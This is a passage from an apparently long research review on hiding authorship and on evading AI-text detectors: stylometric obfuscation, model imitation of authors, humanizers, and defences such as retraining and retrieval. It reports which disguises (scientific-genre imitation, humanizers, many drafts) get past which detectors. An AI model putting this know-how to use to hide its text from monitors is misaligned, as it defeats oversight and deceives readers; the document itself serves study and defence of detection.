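The StyleRemix paper tested its method on presidential speeches, novels, the scholarly passages that Brennan and colleagues had collected, and blogs. Each cell below gives scores for drop rate, grammar, and how much of the content survived, in that order. All scores are out of 100, and higher is better. The Llama column shows the results of simply telling a large model to rewrite the text, and the last column shows the version of StyleRemix that applies all its style changes at once.

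| Texts | Translation | Llama 3 70B | JAMDEC | StyleRemix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 10 / 55 / 89 | 17 / 70 / 80 | 29 / 57 / 56 | 41 / 67 / 77 |
| Novels | 7 / 46 / 85 | 11 / 75 / 82 | 25 / 61 / 59 | 29 / 68 / 76 |
| Scholarly | 2 / 55 / 93 | 3 / 67 / 84 | 6 / 62 / 61 | 9 / 49 / 75 |
| Blogs | 9 / 42 / 84 | 19 / 74 / 78 | 56 / 61 / 45 | 41 / 65 / 74 |

StyleRemix hid authors better than translation or plain rewriting on all four kinds of text, and its content score was usually only a few points lower than that of plain rewriting. JAMDEC hid bloggers better than StyleRemix did, but it lost more than half of the content score. The trade-off that PAN found had therefore become smaller but still existed.

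Even the good results would leave a classifier well above chance. The classifiers averaged 94% accuracy on the original texts. For one that starts at 94%, a drop rate of 41% would leave accuracy at about 55%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three presidents in the test.

In the scholarly row, no program achieved a drop rate above 12%, even though the passages came from the same volunteers whose own attempts at disguise had beaten the classifiers. But the volunteers wrote something new on a new subject, while the software had to keep the content of an existing essay. Desai and colleagues found the same limit in research papers, whose authors stayed almost as recognisable after a rewrite. Subject matter helps identify a writer as well as style, and rewriting can't remove those clues without changing what the text is about.

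### When the classifier has seen the disguise

None of the classifiers described so far had trained on disguised text. In *A Girl Has A Name, And It's*, Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) ran 100 posts by each of 15 bloggers through Mutant-X and through Castro and colleagues' PAN winner. They then trained classifiers on various mixtures of the original and disguised posts. Random guessing among the 15 bloggers would be correct 6.7% of the time.

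| Classifier trained on | Original posts | Castro's program | Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts only | 76.7% | 50.7% | 44.3% |
| Output of Castro's program | 57.3% | 68.6% | 57.3% |
| Output of Mutant-X | 72.0% | 48.5% | 75.7% |
| Output of both programs | 68.3% | 63.9% | 69.0% |
| Original posts and both outputs | 66.3% | 61.2% | 68.8% |

Mutant-X cut the unprepared classifier's accuracy from 76.7% to 44.3%, but a classifier trained on Mutant-X's output was right 75.7% of the time. The bloggers' habits were still in the altered text, and the first classifier's accuracy fell almost entirely because it hadn't been trained on text like this. Training on the output of Castro's program recovered only about two-thirds of the lost accuracy. That program makes more and larger changes to a text than Mutant-X does, and it also does more damage to the wording.

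Knowing which program the hider used helps a lot. A classifier trained on text disguised by Mutant-X scored 48.5% against Castro's program, slightly worse than one trained on no disguised text, although Zhai and colleagues write that training on disguised text always tends to help. A monitor who can't tell which program was used can train on the output of both, which recovers half to three-quarters of the lost accuracy. Adding the original posts to that mixture produces a classifier that can be used on any text, disguised or not, but it is about ten points less accurate on people who aren't hiding.

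The experiment used a closed list, and Zhai and colleagues leave open how well retraining works on an open one.

### Signs that someone altered the text

A monitor must notice the disguise before it can choose the right classifier. Zhai and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, who found that a detector could recognise the output of existing obfuscation programs with high accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite similar work on translation, in which researchers could identify the software and intermediate languages used.

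The examples above suggest why this is possible. Few people write that someone is "holding a bitterness", and a language model would assign such wording a very low probability. Software that produces fluent text leaves oddities too. StyleRemix turned a blogger's casual remark that a teacher was "now on crutches" into "Mr. Curphey, significantly, is navigating our classroom utilizing crutches", which a reader who knew the blog would notice at once.

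A monitor that recognises a disguised text knows which classifier to apply, even though it doesn't yet know who wrote the text. Mistakes at this step do fairly little harm. When Zhai and colleagues treated an ordinary post as a disguised one, accuracy fell from 76.7% to 68.3%. Their best results came from also knowing which program had altered a text, but they only assumed that a monitor could tell.

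### Blending into a group

A hider can avoid odd wording by aiming for the style of an ordinary member of some group. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* to disguise student forum posts, which researchers want as data but privacy rules often stop universities from releasing. Their system reduces each post to a summary and an outline. A language model then writes five new versions, each guided by posts from different students in the same style group, and the system keeps the version whose style is closest to the average of the five.

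To measure how well the rewriting hid the students, Li and colleagues gave three attackers other posts by every student. For each rewritten post, each attacker ranked the students by how likely they were to be its author. A post's score is 1 divided by the true author's rank, so tenth place scores 0.1. Li and colleagues divided each attacker's average score by the average expected from guessing. Rewriting lowered this ratio for all three attackers on all three collections of posts. The reduction was largest for the strongest attacker, which used the style embedding that Rivera-Soto and colleagues published in 2021.

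Rewriting made the students harder to identify, but some risk remained. On posts from one large US university, methods that removed more of the original style hid the writers better. Student raters judged Li and colleagues' rewrites closer to the original writer's style than those of three rival methods in 67% to 71% of comparisons, although the raters often disagreed with each other. Keeping a group's voice also keeps some of the individual's voice. Two of the three attackers only compared embeddings and had no training on rewritten posts, so the results of Zhai and colleagues suggest that a prepared attacker would do better.

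### Which lessons apply to language models

The gap between prepared and unprepared classifiers should also appear with disguised model text, because it depends on the classifier's training data and hardly at all on whether the author is human. The trade-off between hiding authorship and writing well may be weaker for models. Mutant-X produced bad English because it swapped words one at a time, whereas current models can rewrite a whole passage fluently.

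A monitor can collect far more writing from a model than an investigator can from a person. Brennan and colleagues had about 6,500 words from each volunteer, and a real suspect may have left less. Anyone with access to a model can have it write thousands of texts, as Sun and colleagues did, and can choose the subject. Choosing the subject removes the problem that Wang and colleagues found, because the monitor can compare a suspicious product review with other product reviews by the same model. The monitor can also tell the model to disguise its writing and train a classifier on the results. Every copy of the model has the same habits, so a classifier trained on one copy's writing should also help identify the others.

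The monitor has this advantage only if it can run the model, which rules out a company's private variant, and can guess roughly what instructions the hider gave it. If the guess is wrong, the monitor's training could be as useless as training on Mutant-X was against Castro's program.

A model also has advantages over human writers in disguising its style. Brennan and colleagues' volunteers had an hour and no feedback, and they mostly relied on short words and short sentences. A model has learned from writing in almost every style, doesn't get tired, and can produce a hundred drafts for an operator to choose from. It can change its style on request, but it is less certain whether it can also drop habits that the request doesn't mention. When Sun and colleagues told models to avoid formatting, the models did, but a retrained classifier could still easily tell them apart.

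## Can a model hide by being told to write like someone else?

The simplest way to disguise a model's text is to ask the model to write in a different style, perhaps giving it a few samples of someone's writing. This requires no rewriting software or further training. Models readily follow such requests, but the best detectors still catch most of the resulting text. The text they miss is concentrated in certain kinds of writing.

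### Three detectors and 99 human authors

In 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested this disguise on the commercial detectors Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words, five from each of 99 authors. A third of the authors were bloggers, a third fiction writers and a third scientists. All the passages date from before 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have written any of them.

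Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then each wrote two passages for every author. For the first, the model read the author's five passages and wrote something new in the same style, on a subject it chose. For the second, it got no samples, only a plain request for a piece on the same subject, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This produced 297 imitations and 297 plain passages. Pairing them by subject provides the control that Brennan and colleagues' experiment on human disguise lacked.

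| Texts | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 | 19 of 495 (4%) |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0 of 297 | 2 of 297 | 1 of 297 |
| Imitations missed | 30 of 297 (10%) | 32 of 297 (11%) | 53 of 297 (18%) |
| Imitations missed: fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed: blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed: scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

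The detectors missed less than 1% of the plain passages and between 10% and 18% of the imitations, so imitation made text much more likely to evade detection but still usually failed.

Pangram and GPTZero sometimes label a text "Mixed", meaning that a person and an AI each wrote part of it. Epoch AI counted this label as a miss, since none of its passages were mixed. Counting it as a catch would lower Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. The right way to count it depends on how the monitor uses the label. A platform that removes only fully AI-written posts would leave a "Mixed" post up, while a fraud investigator would probably look at it more closely.

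Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 imitations of scientists (48%), the highest miss rate among the 27 combinations of detector, model and genre. With so few passages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds, and chance probably helped make this the highest of the 27 rates. The difference between genres is much better supported. Every detector missed at least 24 of the 99 scientific imitations and at most 5 of the 99 fictional ones.

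Originality.ai wrongly flagged 10% of the human fiction, so it may have missed few of the fiction imitations partly because it flags fiction too readily. Pangram and GPTZero missed even fewer without flagging any human passage.

These rates describe a single attempt. An operator with access to the detector could ask for ten drafts and keep one that passes. If each draft independently had a 10% chance of passing, at least one of the ten would pass 65% of the time. It is also unclear from Epoch AI's test whether the three companies had already trained their detectors on imitations.

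### PAN's harder contest

PAN, which ran the earlier contests in masking human authors, has held a yearly contest in detecting AI text, called Voight-Kampff, since 2024. Some participants build detectors, while others, in a partner project called ELOQUENT, submit AI texts meant to fool the detectors.

The first edition of the task was fairly easy. *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task at PAN* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how each detector received one human text and one AI text and had to pick out the human one. On ordinary pairs, the best detector scored 0.995 on an average of five measures, where 1 is perfect. Across all 70 versions of the test, it scored 0.924. The hardest versions used German texts, texts cut to 35 words, or texts with letters replaced by look-alike characters.

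Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe the next edition in an overview with the same title. They write that the first task had been "of little challenge" even with obfuscated text. They made the 2025 edition harder by giving detectors one text at a time and adding newer models and more kinds of disguise.

Many of the new test texts were based on the neighbourhood essays that Brennan and colleagues, and later Wang, Juola and Riddell, collected from human volunteers. GPT-4o summarised each essay and listed its stylistic quirks. Other models then wrote a new essay from the summary, with instructions to follow that style to mask their own. For some essays the organisers gave stranger instructions, such as to write like a seven-year-old, use alliteration, or change the usual English word order.

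The winning detector, by a participant named Macko, scored 0.989. On average across the test sets, it missed 1.8% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the human ones. Most of the other 23 teams' detectors missed between 9% and 16% of the AI texts.

Writing like a child fooled most detectors most of the time. Changing the word order had a moderate effect, and alliteration had no significant effect. The child's style worked even better against the ten highest-ranked detectors than against the detectors as a whole. Bevendorff and colleagues suspect that those ten had overfit to the kinds of text in their training data.

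None of the style instructions affected Macko's detector, which supports that explanation. PAN's training texts contained no essays in a child's style, so the detector must have recognised traces of AI writing that remained in the child-style essays. Macko trained a large language model as the detector, altered some of its training texts with look-alike characters, and kept the version that did best on texts from 18 other datasets.

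More training data alone doesn't seem to be enough. In *StylOch at PAN*, Ochab, Matias and colleagues (2025) trained a stylometric detector on more than half a million texts but didn't prepare it for any disguise. It missed 15% of the AI texts, while a simple word-counting classifier that PAN's organisers supplied for comparison missed 9%.

One team's ELOQUENT entries allow a comparison between instructions and later rewriting, because they used the same small model, Qwen3-8B. On average, the detectors missed 8% of the texts that the model wrote in assigned personas, but 61% of the texts that were translated into another language and back. Each entry had only about 22 texts, so these figures are rough, but the difference is large. Of all ten entries, the one that assigned personas was the least effective at evading detection.

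PAN centred its 2026 contest on imitation, telling the models to change their style and mimic a specific human author (*Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026*, 2026). One participant's paper, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (Condrey, 2026), reports an AUROC of 0.891 on the new test texts for a detector that scored 0.979 on the 2025 ones, which suggests that this edition was harder again. Six other entries ranked above it, so 0.891 isn't the limit of what detectors can do. The drop can't be attributed to imitation alone, because PAN had also said the test would include new models and unknown disguises.

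### Passing as one particular person

In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tested a stricter goal, passing as one particular writer of Amazon product reviews. They chose 100 reviewers with consistent styles. For each task, they gave the model three reviews by one reviewer, about 2,100 words in total, and asked it to write a new review in that person's style about a different kind of product. Six models wrote 400 reviews each, half from a simple request and half from a longer one that described what to imitate and forbade copying.

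Gupta and Ishihara judged the imitations with the style embedding that Rivera-Soto and colleagues had developed for human authors. They measured cosine distance, which is 1 minus cosine similarity, so a smaller number means a closer match. Two reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.371 apart. A threshold of 0.265 best separated the two groups, so they counted an imitation as successful if its distance from the reviews that the model had read was below 0.265.

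| Model | Average distance from the reviewer | Successful imitations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.300 | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.377 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.490 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.449 | 0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0.484 | 0% |

GPT-5.2 Pro, the sixth model, also never succeeded. Except for Gemini's, the imitations were on average further from their target than another customer's review. The longer request made little difference to most models' imitations but made Grok's clearly worse.

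Gemini's lead came largely from copying. In the 200 reviews it wrote from the bare request, Gupta and Ishihara found 743 exact matches with sentences in the reviews it had read. Claude had 11. People also reuse their own phrases, but a comparison of the reviewers' own texts found only 58 exact matches. Gemini once kept almost all of a reviewer's sentence about having bought a Proctor-Silex appliance and replaced the brand with "the off-brand torture device". Telling Gemini not to copy only reduced the matches to 690.

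Copied sentences bring a text closer to the author's style, and may help it get past an AI detector, because the author really did write them. But a monitor who has the author's earlier posts can search them for repeated sentences. A monitor who relies only on a style score would mistake the copying for skilled imitation.

The more alike a person's own reviews were, the more closely the models imitated them, and this pattern was clear for five of the six models. Having an unusual style made no consistent difference. This complicates the explanation for why human volunteers imitated Cormac McCarthy so well, since his style is both distinctive and consistent. Gupta and Ishihara picked the most consistent reviewers from more than 2,000, so models would probably do worse with ordinary reviewers.

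### Why detectors still catch most imitations

A model given samples of an author's work can copy the conspicuous features of the style, such as short sentences, sarcasm or frequent capital letters. But it may still choose hundreds of other words in its usual way, and detectors use those choices too.

The product reviews contain some evidence for this. When Gupta and Ishihara trained a classifier to tell the six models and the human reviewers apart, the most useful features included "the", "it" and contractions such as "I've" and "don't". Few people would think to mention these when describing someone's style. Most of the models also picked up the reviewers' general manner but repeated less of their phrasing than the reviewers themselves did, missing the favourite phrases that make one person's writing recognisable.

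Predictability is another trace that can survive imitation. *Decoding AI Authorship* (2026) lists perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, among the markers that separate AI imitations of literary and political authors from the originals. Imitation should weaken this signal somewhat. A model given five passages by an author will assign a higher probability to that author's favourite words, but a detector scores the finished text without those passages and may assign the same words a low probability. This can't be the main reason detectors missed the imitations Epoch AI tested, because GPTZero relies on perplexity and Pangram doesn't, yet they missed almost the same share.

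Condrey argues more generally that detectors should measure how a text's vocabulary is distributed, for example how many of its words occur only once, and ignore the mannerisms of particular models. One such mannerism, a phrase that DeepSeek's R1 model used to introduce its answers, appeared in 94% of the AI-written training texts in a separate PAN task on detecting AI reasoning, but in none of the test texts. Vocabulary measures can be calculated for any text, but adding them raised Condrey's score by 0.172 on texts like the training data and by only 0.009 on the real test. So there isn't much evidence yet that they still help when the subject changes, let alone when a model deliberately disguises its writing.

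### Why scientific writing helps the disguise

Scientific papers follow strict conventions about structure, tone and vocabulary, which leave people and models less freedom to write differently from each other. A detector therefore has fewer differences to use. Fiction leaves far more open, including the imagery, the dialogue and the ending, so a model's habits can show in many more places.

The 2025 PAN contest also suggests this. Bevendorff and colleagues attribute the false alarms on ELOQUENT's human texts to an excerpt from the Maastricht Treaty and an introduction to language models. AI texts seemed to pass as human most easily when the subject was instructions for session moderators, an explanation of free software, or a Wikipedia article about saffron. Both kinds of error involved formal or explanatory prose, though there were only 22 human texts. Gupta and Ishihara also cite a 2025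 study by a different Wang and colleagues, in which models imitated individual people better in news articles and emails than in blogs and forums.

Convention can't be the whole explanation, because when the models Epoch AI tested wrote about scientific subjects from a plain request, the three detectors missed only one of 99 passages between them. The samples must also have helped the models avoid detection. A plain request probably produces a model's usual explanatory prose, whereas five passages from real papers show it how specialists write and give it sentences to copy. Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour with the product reviews raises the possibility that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got some of its scientific imitations past Pangram by copying text. Epoch AI doesn't report checking for this.

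A monitor should therefore trust a "human" verdict less for a formal document than for a short story. Lowering the threshold for formal documents would raise the risk of falsely accusing people who write treaties and research papers.

### Does the disguise hide which model wrote the text?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Researchers seem not to have published any experiment in which they told a model to conceal which model it was and then measured whether a monitor could still name it. PAN's 2025 organisers told models to mask their own style, but the detectors only had to classify texts as human or AI.

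The closest available test is the classifier that Gupta and Ishihara trained on the product reviews. It picked the right source out of seven, the six models and human reviewers, about 87% of the time, where guessing would give about 14%. It never trained on imitations of the reviewers it was tested on. Although every model had imitated the same 100 people, each model's texts formed their own cluster when Gupta and Ishihara plotted the style embeddings, except that the two versions of GPT-5.2 overlapped heavily.

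Gemini was the hardest model to identify. The classifier identified it correctly less than 74% of the time. When it was wrong, it most often mistook Gemini's reviews for human ones, which is consistent with how much human text those reviews contained.

The 87% figure comes from conditions that favoured the monitor. The list of sources was closed, and the classifier had trained on other imitations by the same models in the same genre. Some of the signal may also be easy to remove. Several contractions appear twice among the most useful features, probably because the classifier treated curly and straight apostrophes as different characters.

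The models were told only to sound like a particular customer, so they had no reason to suppress their own habits. A model told to hide its identity might be harder to identify, because it could avoid the habits it knows about.

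## Does rewriting the text afterwards hide its source?

An operator can also let the model write in its usual style and then pass the text through a second system, either an ordinary paraphraser or a humanizer designed to beat detectors. Results vary widely in recent tests of this method. The detector Pangram missed at most 5% of humanized texts in one test and more than 96% in another.

### Early paraphrasing tests

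*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) introduced DIPPER, a paraphraser that rewrites whole paragraphs and lets the user choose how much to change. The researchers ran it on 300-token passages by three models and set every detector to a false-positive rate of 1%. DetectGPT, the forerunner of Fast-DetectGPT, caught 70.3% of GPT-2's passages before paraphrasing and 4.6% after the heaviest paraphrasing.

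The detectors were weak even before paraphrasing, though. OpenAI's own classifier caught 30% of the text by GPT-3.5, the newest model in the test, before paraphrasing and 15.6% afterwards. GPTZero's detection rate fell from 7.1% to 1.8%, and DetectGPT caught almost nothing even before paraphrasing. OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023 because of its low accuracy.

Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested the same paraphraser against a wider range of detectors in *RAID*, a collection of more than six million texts by 11 models. The collection includes 11 kinds of alteration, each applied once and without knowledge of the detector. The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector caught at a false-positive rate of 5%. RADAR is a classifier that its developers trained against a paraphraser, and GLTR is an early likelihood method.

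| Detector | Unaltered | Paraphrased | Some words swapped for synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai | 85.0% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 80.3% | 43.5% |
| RADAR | 70.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 64.0% | 61.0% |
| GLTR | 62.6% | 47.2% | 31.2% |
| Classifier trained on GPT-2's text | 56.7% | 72.9% | 79.4% |

Paraphrasing seriously weakened only one of these six detectors and considerably improved two. Dugan and colleagues think the paraphraser made the texts more like the ones those two had trained on. The paraphraser, DIPPER, is built on a language model from the same period as GPT-2, so its output probably resembles GPT-2's. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is, so it makes sense that swapping synonyms hurt it far more than paraphrasing did. Synonyms chosen word by word are often slightly odd, while a paraphraser is itself a language model and tends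 to pick likely words.

### Looking for the original text

Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defence that ignores style altogether. The provider of a model stores everything the model writes. When someone submits a suspicious text, the provider searches the store for an earlier output with similar content. If the search turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, the score is:

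score = the highest cosine similarity between the submitted text and any stored output

The provider attributes the text to its model if the score passes a threshold. An unchanged output scores 1, and a paraphrase scores somewhat less. A human text can also pass the threshold if its content happens to be similar to that of a stored output, and this risk grows as the provider stores more outputs.

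Krishna and colleagues tested the search on a store of 15 million outputs. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found the originals of 97.3% of paraphrased book-style passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia-style passages. With only one million stored outputs, the figures were 98.3% and 90.0%. The drop for Wikipedia-style passages is worrying because a popular service may answer millions of requests a day and would have more than 15 million outputs to store within days.

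An older search technique called BM25, which looks for shared words and gives rare ones more weight, worked better than searching by meaning. In a smaller test with 3,000 stored answers by GPT-2, BM25 caught 97.8% of the heaviest paraphrases, compared with 87.7% for the search by meaning. Paraphrasers presumably keep most names and technical terms, since changing them would change what the text is about.

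Retrieval works poorly on short texts. It caught fewer than a quarter of paraphrases cut to 20 words, and its accuracy levelled off at about 50 words. Repeated paraphrasing also weakens it. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut retrieval's accuracy by 75%. The survey adds that nobody knows whether those texts kept their original meaning. Krishna and colleagues expected repeated paraphrasing to change a text's meaning too much for the result to be useful.

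Retrieval doesn't depend on how human the text sounds, which is a large advantage over every method that relies on a fingerprint. Some researchers argued in 2023 that even the best possible detector must approach guessing as models come to write like people, but Krishna and colleagues pointed out that this argument doesn't apply to a search through stored text. However, only the provider can run the search, and it finds nothing if the operator used an open-weight model on their own computer. It also creates a privacy risk, because anyone who can submit texts can probe what the model has written for other people. And a match doesn't show that the model came up with the content, because a person who asked the model to polish their own draft would also get one.

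### Why recent tests disagree

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, ran nearly 8,000 AI texts through a humanizer called StealthGPT. Four models had written the texts to match human reviews, blogs, news articles, novel excerpts and résumés. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash write three versions of each of 642 published academic abstracts, then ran those versions through another humanizer, Undetectable AI.

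| Humanizer | Detector | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StealthGPT | Pangram | 0–2.0% | 0–5.0% |
| StealthGPT | Originality.ai | 0–4.5% | 2.3–20.7% |
| StealthGPT | GPTZero | 0–7.0% | 25.5–77.3% |
| Undetectable AI | Pangram | 13.5–19.4% | 96.6–98.5% |
| Undetectable AI | GPTZero | 38.4–44.2% | 96.0–96.1% |

The ranges cover the genres and models in the StealthGPT test, and abstracts from two periods (2013–15 and 2023–25) in the other. In both tests, humanizers often defeated GPTZero. The results differ mainly for Pangram, for several possible reasons.

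The detector's version is unlikely to explain the difference in results, because the newer version did worse. Jabarian and Imas used the May 2025 version of Pangram, while Karr and colleagues used version 3.2 in 2026.

Different thresholds may explain a little of the difference between the two studies' results. Karr and colleagues counted a text as caught if it scored at least 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. For their main results, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold that best separated human from AI text in each genre, and Pangram's was as low as 0.0021 for restaurant reviews. If they kept these thresholds for the humanized texts, a restaurant review that scored 0.01 would have counted as caught. Recent abstracts averaged 0.03 to 0.04 on Pangram after humanizing, so a threshold that low might have caught some of them too. But the thresholds for novels and résumés were at or just below 1,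 and Pangram caught every humanized text in both genres.

Length doesn't explain the disagreement either. The abstracts averaged about 230 words after humanizing. The Amazon reviews averaged only about 80 words before humanizing, yet Pangram missed no more than 5% of them.

The kind of text probably matters more. Pangram also did worst on scientific writing in Epoch AI's test of imitations. Leftover human wording can't account for the result, although two of the three AI versions of each abstract were rewrites of a person's text and may have kept some of it. Gemini wrote the third version from the body of the paper, and Pangram missed fewer than 3% of these new abstracts before humanizing. Karr and colleagues don't give a separate figure for them afterwards, but they made up a third of the humanized versions, and Pangram caught at most 3.4% of all those versions. Even if every text it caught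 was a new abstract, it missed about 90% of the new abstracts.

A third test contradicts the remaining explanation, that Undetectable AI is the better humanizer. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) analyses the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which runs AI-written essays, emails, blog posts and news articles through 11 commercial humanizers. Seven commercial detectors then rate how likely each result is to be human-written. Undetectable AI's texts averaged 0.13, the lowest of the 11 tools, and StealthGPT's averaged 0.60.

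So a humanizer can fail badly in one test and succeed almost completely in another. Detectors may have learned to recognise a tool between August and October, or the tool may work much better on abstracts than on emails. It probably matters whether a detector has trained on a humanizer's output, as it did for the programs that disguised human authors. Pangram's developers know this approach, since two people who wrote its technical report also worked on DAMAGE, a 2025 study that examined 19 humanizers and then trained a detector to withstand them. But none of the three tests establishes which tools Pangram had trained on, so it remains a guess that training explains the different results.

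### When rewriting makes text easier to detect

Rewriting AI text doesn't always help hide its source. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to rewrite 200 AI texts from each of two collections of answers to questions. The model first rewrote them lightly, varying the sentence lengths and making the tone less formal, and then more heavily. Five classifiers, all trained on ChatGPT's answers, scored each version against human texts.

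Light rewriting raised the AUROC in nine of the ten combinations of classifier and collection. In the tenth, it fell from 0.990 to 0.951, although Baidya and colleagues state that the AUROC rose "without exception". They think it rose because the small model added patterns of its own to ChatGPT's. Heavy rewriting lowered the AUROC below its starting point in eight of the ten combinations. After heavy rewriting, the best classifier on the collection of ChatGPT answers still scored 0.962, compared with 0.990 before any rewriting.

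These results don't contradict those of Karr and colleagues. A commercial humanizer is designed to beat detectors, while Qwen2.5-1.5B is a general-purpose model small enough to run on a phone. The classifiers were also tested on old ChatGPT text, which is unusually easy to recognise. The experiment does show that a casual rewrite by whatever model is available may leave the hider worse off.

Wang, Zhu and Chen found something similar in a separate experiment with an open humanizer and passages from US government agencies. The AI drafts were rewrites of the human passages in deliberately stiff prose. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars barely distinguished these drafts from the originals, but humanizing the drafts raised the detectors' AUROCs from 0.567 to 0.688 and from 0.543 to 0.654, respectively. The AUROC of Jev, a general-purpose decision model, fell from 0.943 to 0.864. Whether the same rewrite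 helps or hurts an operator trying to hide the text's source can therefore depend on the detector.

### What humanizers do to the facts

A humanizer that garbles the message is of little use to a careful deceiver. Krishna and colleagues checked their paraphrases with a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning, and at least 88% scored above the average for paraphrases by people. But a similarity score hardly changes when a rewrite alters a date or a price, which can be an important error.

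Some of the rewrites that Jabarian and Imas print are bad because they add claims that weren't in the original. GPT-4.1 had written two sentences about respectful words for people of short stature, and StealthGPT added that the advice came from a 2017 recommendation by a "Council of Mayo Clinic". In a news story about a failed bill in North Dakota, StealthGPT added that the bill failed "thanks to a recent court loss", though the original mentions no court.

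Wang and colleagues measured such damage with a program that listed the numbers, dates, names and quoted phrases in each of the leaderboard's 33 source texts and checked whether they survived humanizing. Twenty of the texts contained at least one such detail. Each of the 11 tools changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35% to 65% of those 20 texts.

Most of the changes were to words in quotation marks, and many of these were harmless. Only 6 of the 15 quoted phrases were statements by named people. The others included sample lines for asking a manager for a promotion, which a tool can reword without making anything false. When only changes to numbers and names are counted, the 11 tools altered between 11% and 58% of the documents, and ten of them altered at least a fifth.

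The error count includes some false errors and misses some real ones. The program counted "twenty years" as an error where the source had "two decades". It couldn't detect inventions like the Mayo Clinic recommendation, because it only checked whether details from the source appeared in the rewrite. It also missed a change from resting "2–3 days before the event" to taking it easy the day before, because the number 2 appeared elsewhere in the text. Other AI systems checked the program's results, but no human did.

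If disguising text makes it less accurate, the tools that evade detectors best should also keep the fewest facts. Wang and colleagues tested this with a rank correlation, which would be −1 if ranking the tools on one measure gave the exact reverse of their ranking on the other, and 0 if the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation was −0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. This suggests a trade-off, but with 11 tools and 20 documents it could be due to chance.

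Individual tools don't fit the claim very well. The tool that evaded detectors best, with an average human rating of 0.96, did alter a number or name in 58% of documents. But a tool rated 0.87 did so in only 21%, the same as one rated 0.18. Undetectable AI, which fooled the detectors least, still did so in 32%. Some humanizers therefore introduce errors that don't help them evade detection.

The open humanizer that Wang and colleagues tried on the government passages was much more accurate. It kept at least 97% of the numbers and almost 99% of the names, although it reworded most of the quotations despite an instruction to leave them alone. On average, four detectors missed about 73% of its output. At the same false-positive rate, they had already missed about 77% of the drafts before humanizing, so the tool did little to hide the text from them.

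An operator can also check a humanized text against the original and correct the errors, or have another model do it, so the loss of accuracy is mainly a problem for people who use these tools without reading the results. Investigators can still look for such errors, since a fluent message with a wrong date or a nonexistent source may have been through a humanizer.

### Detecting the content instead of the wording

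Humanizers mostly leave the content of a text alone, so a detector might do better by concentrating on it. Bao, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Triospect*, developed a method along these lines that builds on Fast-DetectGPT. It works in three steps:

1. A language model makes two new versions of the text. One says the same thing in simpler words, and the other keeps the style but changes the subject.
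2. Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both versions.
3. A statistical model compares the three scores with those of known human and AI texts, and works out which group the text more probably belongs to.

The simplified version matters most because a model removes a humanizer's odd word choices when it simplifies the text. The score then depends mainly on which points the text makes and how it connects them.

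Bao and colleagues tested this on essays, paper introductions, stories and news disguised by hand, with three commercial humanizers, or by prompting a language model. Disguise cut Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC from 0.913 to 0.627, and Triospect raised it to 0.850. The improvement looks smaller at a false-positive rate of 1%, where Fast-DetectGPT caught 81% of the texts before disguise and 31% afterwards, and Triospect caught 44% of the disguised ones. Raidar, an older method that has a model rewrite a text several times and compares the versions, reached a higher AUROC of 0.911, but it took about nine times as long per text and caught 41% at the same false-positive rate.

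Also, Triospect's statistical model was trained on texts disguised in the same ways as the test texts, although Bao and colleagues report that 20 pairs of examples are enough. A monitor facing a new humanizer could probably collect that many in an afternoon.

Commercial tools hid the texts' AI origin much better than people did. Five annotators edited 250 AI texts by replacing words, restructuring sentences and reordering paragraphs, changing more than half of each text. Fast-DetectGPT still detected these texts easily, but it often failed on the output of the commercial tools. The annotators followed fixed instructions, worked in a second language and had not been asked to evade detection, so a motivated writer might do better.

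Bao and colleagues repeated the test on news in three other languages, with disguised and undisguised AI texts together. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.773 for French, 0.696 for Spanish and 0.465 for Arabic, and Triospect's was 0.841, 0.791 and 0.616. Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.729 on English news, so detection was no harder in French than in English. The Arabic results are poor mainly because the language model that computes the scores handles Arabic poorly. Computing them with a model that handles Arabic better raised Triospect's AUROC to 0.792.

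### Experienced readers

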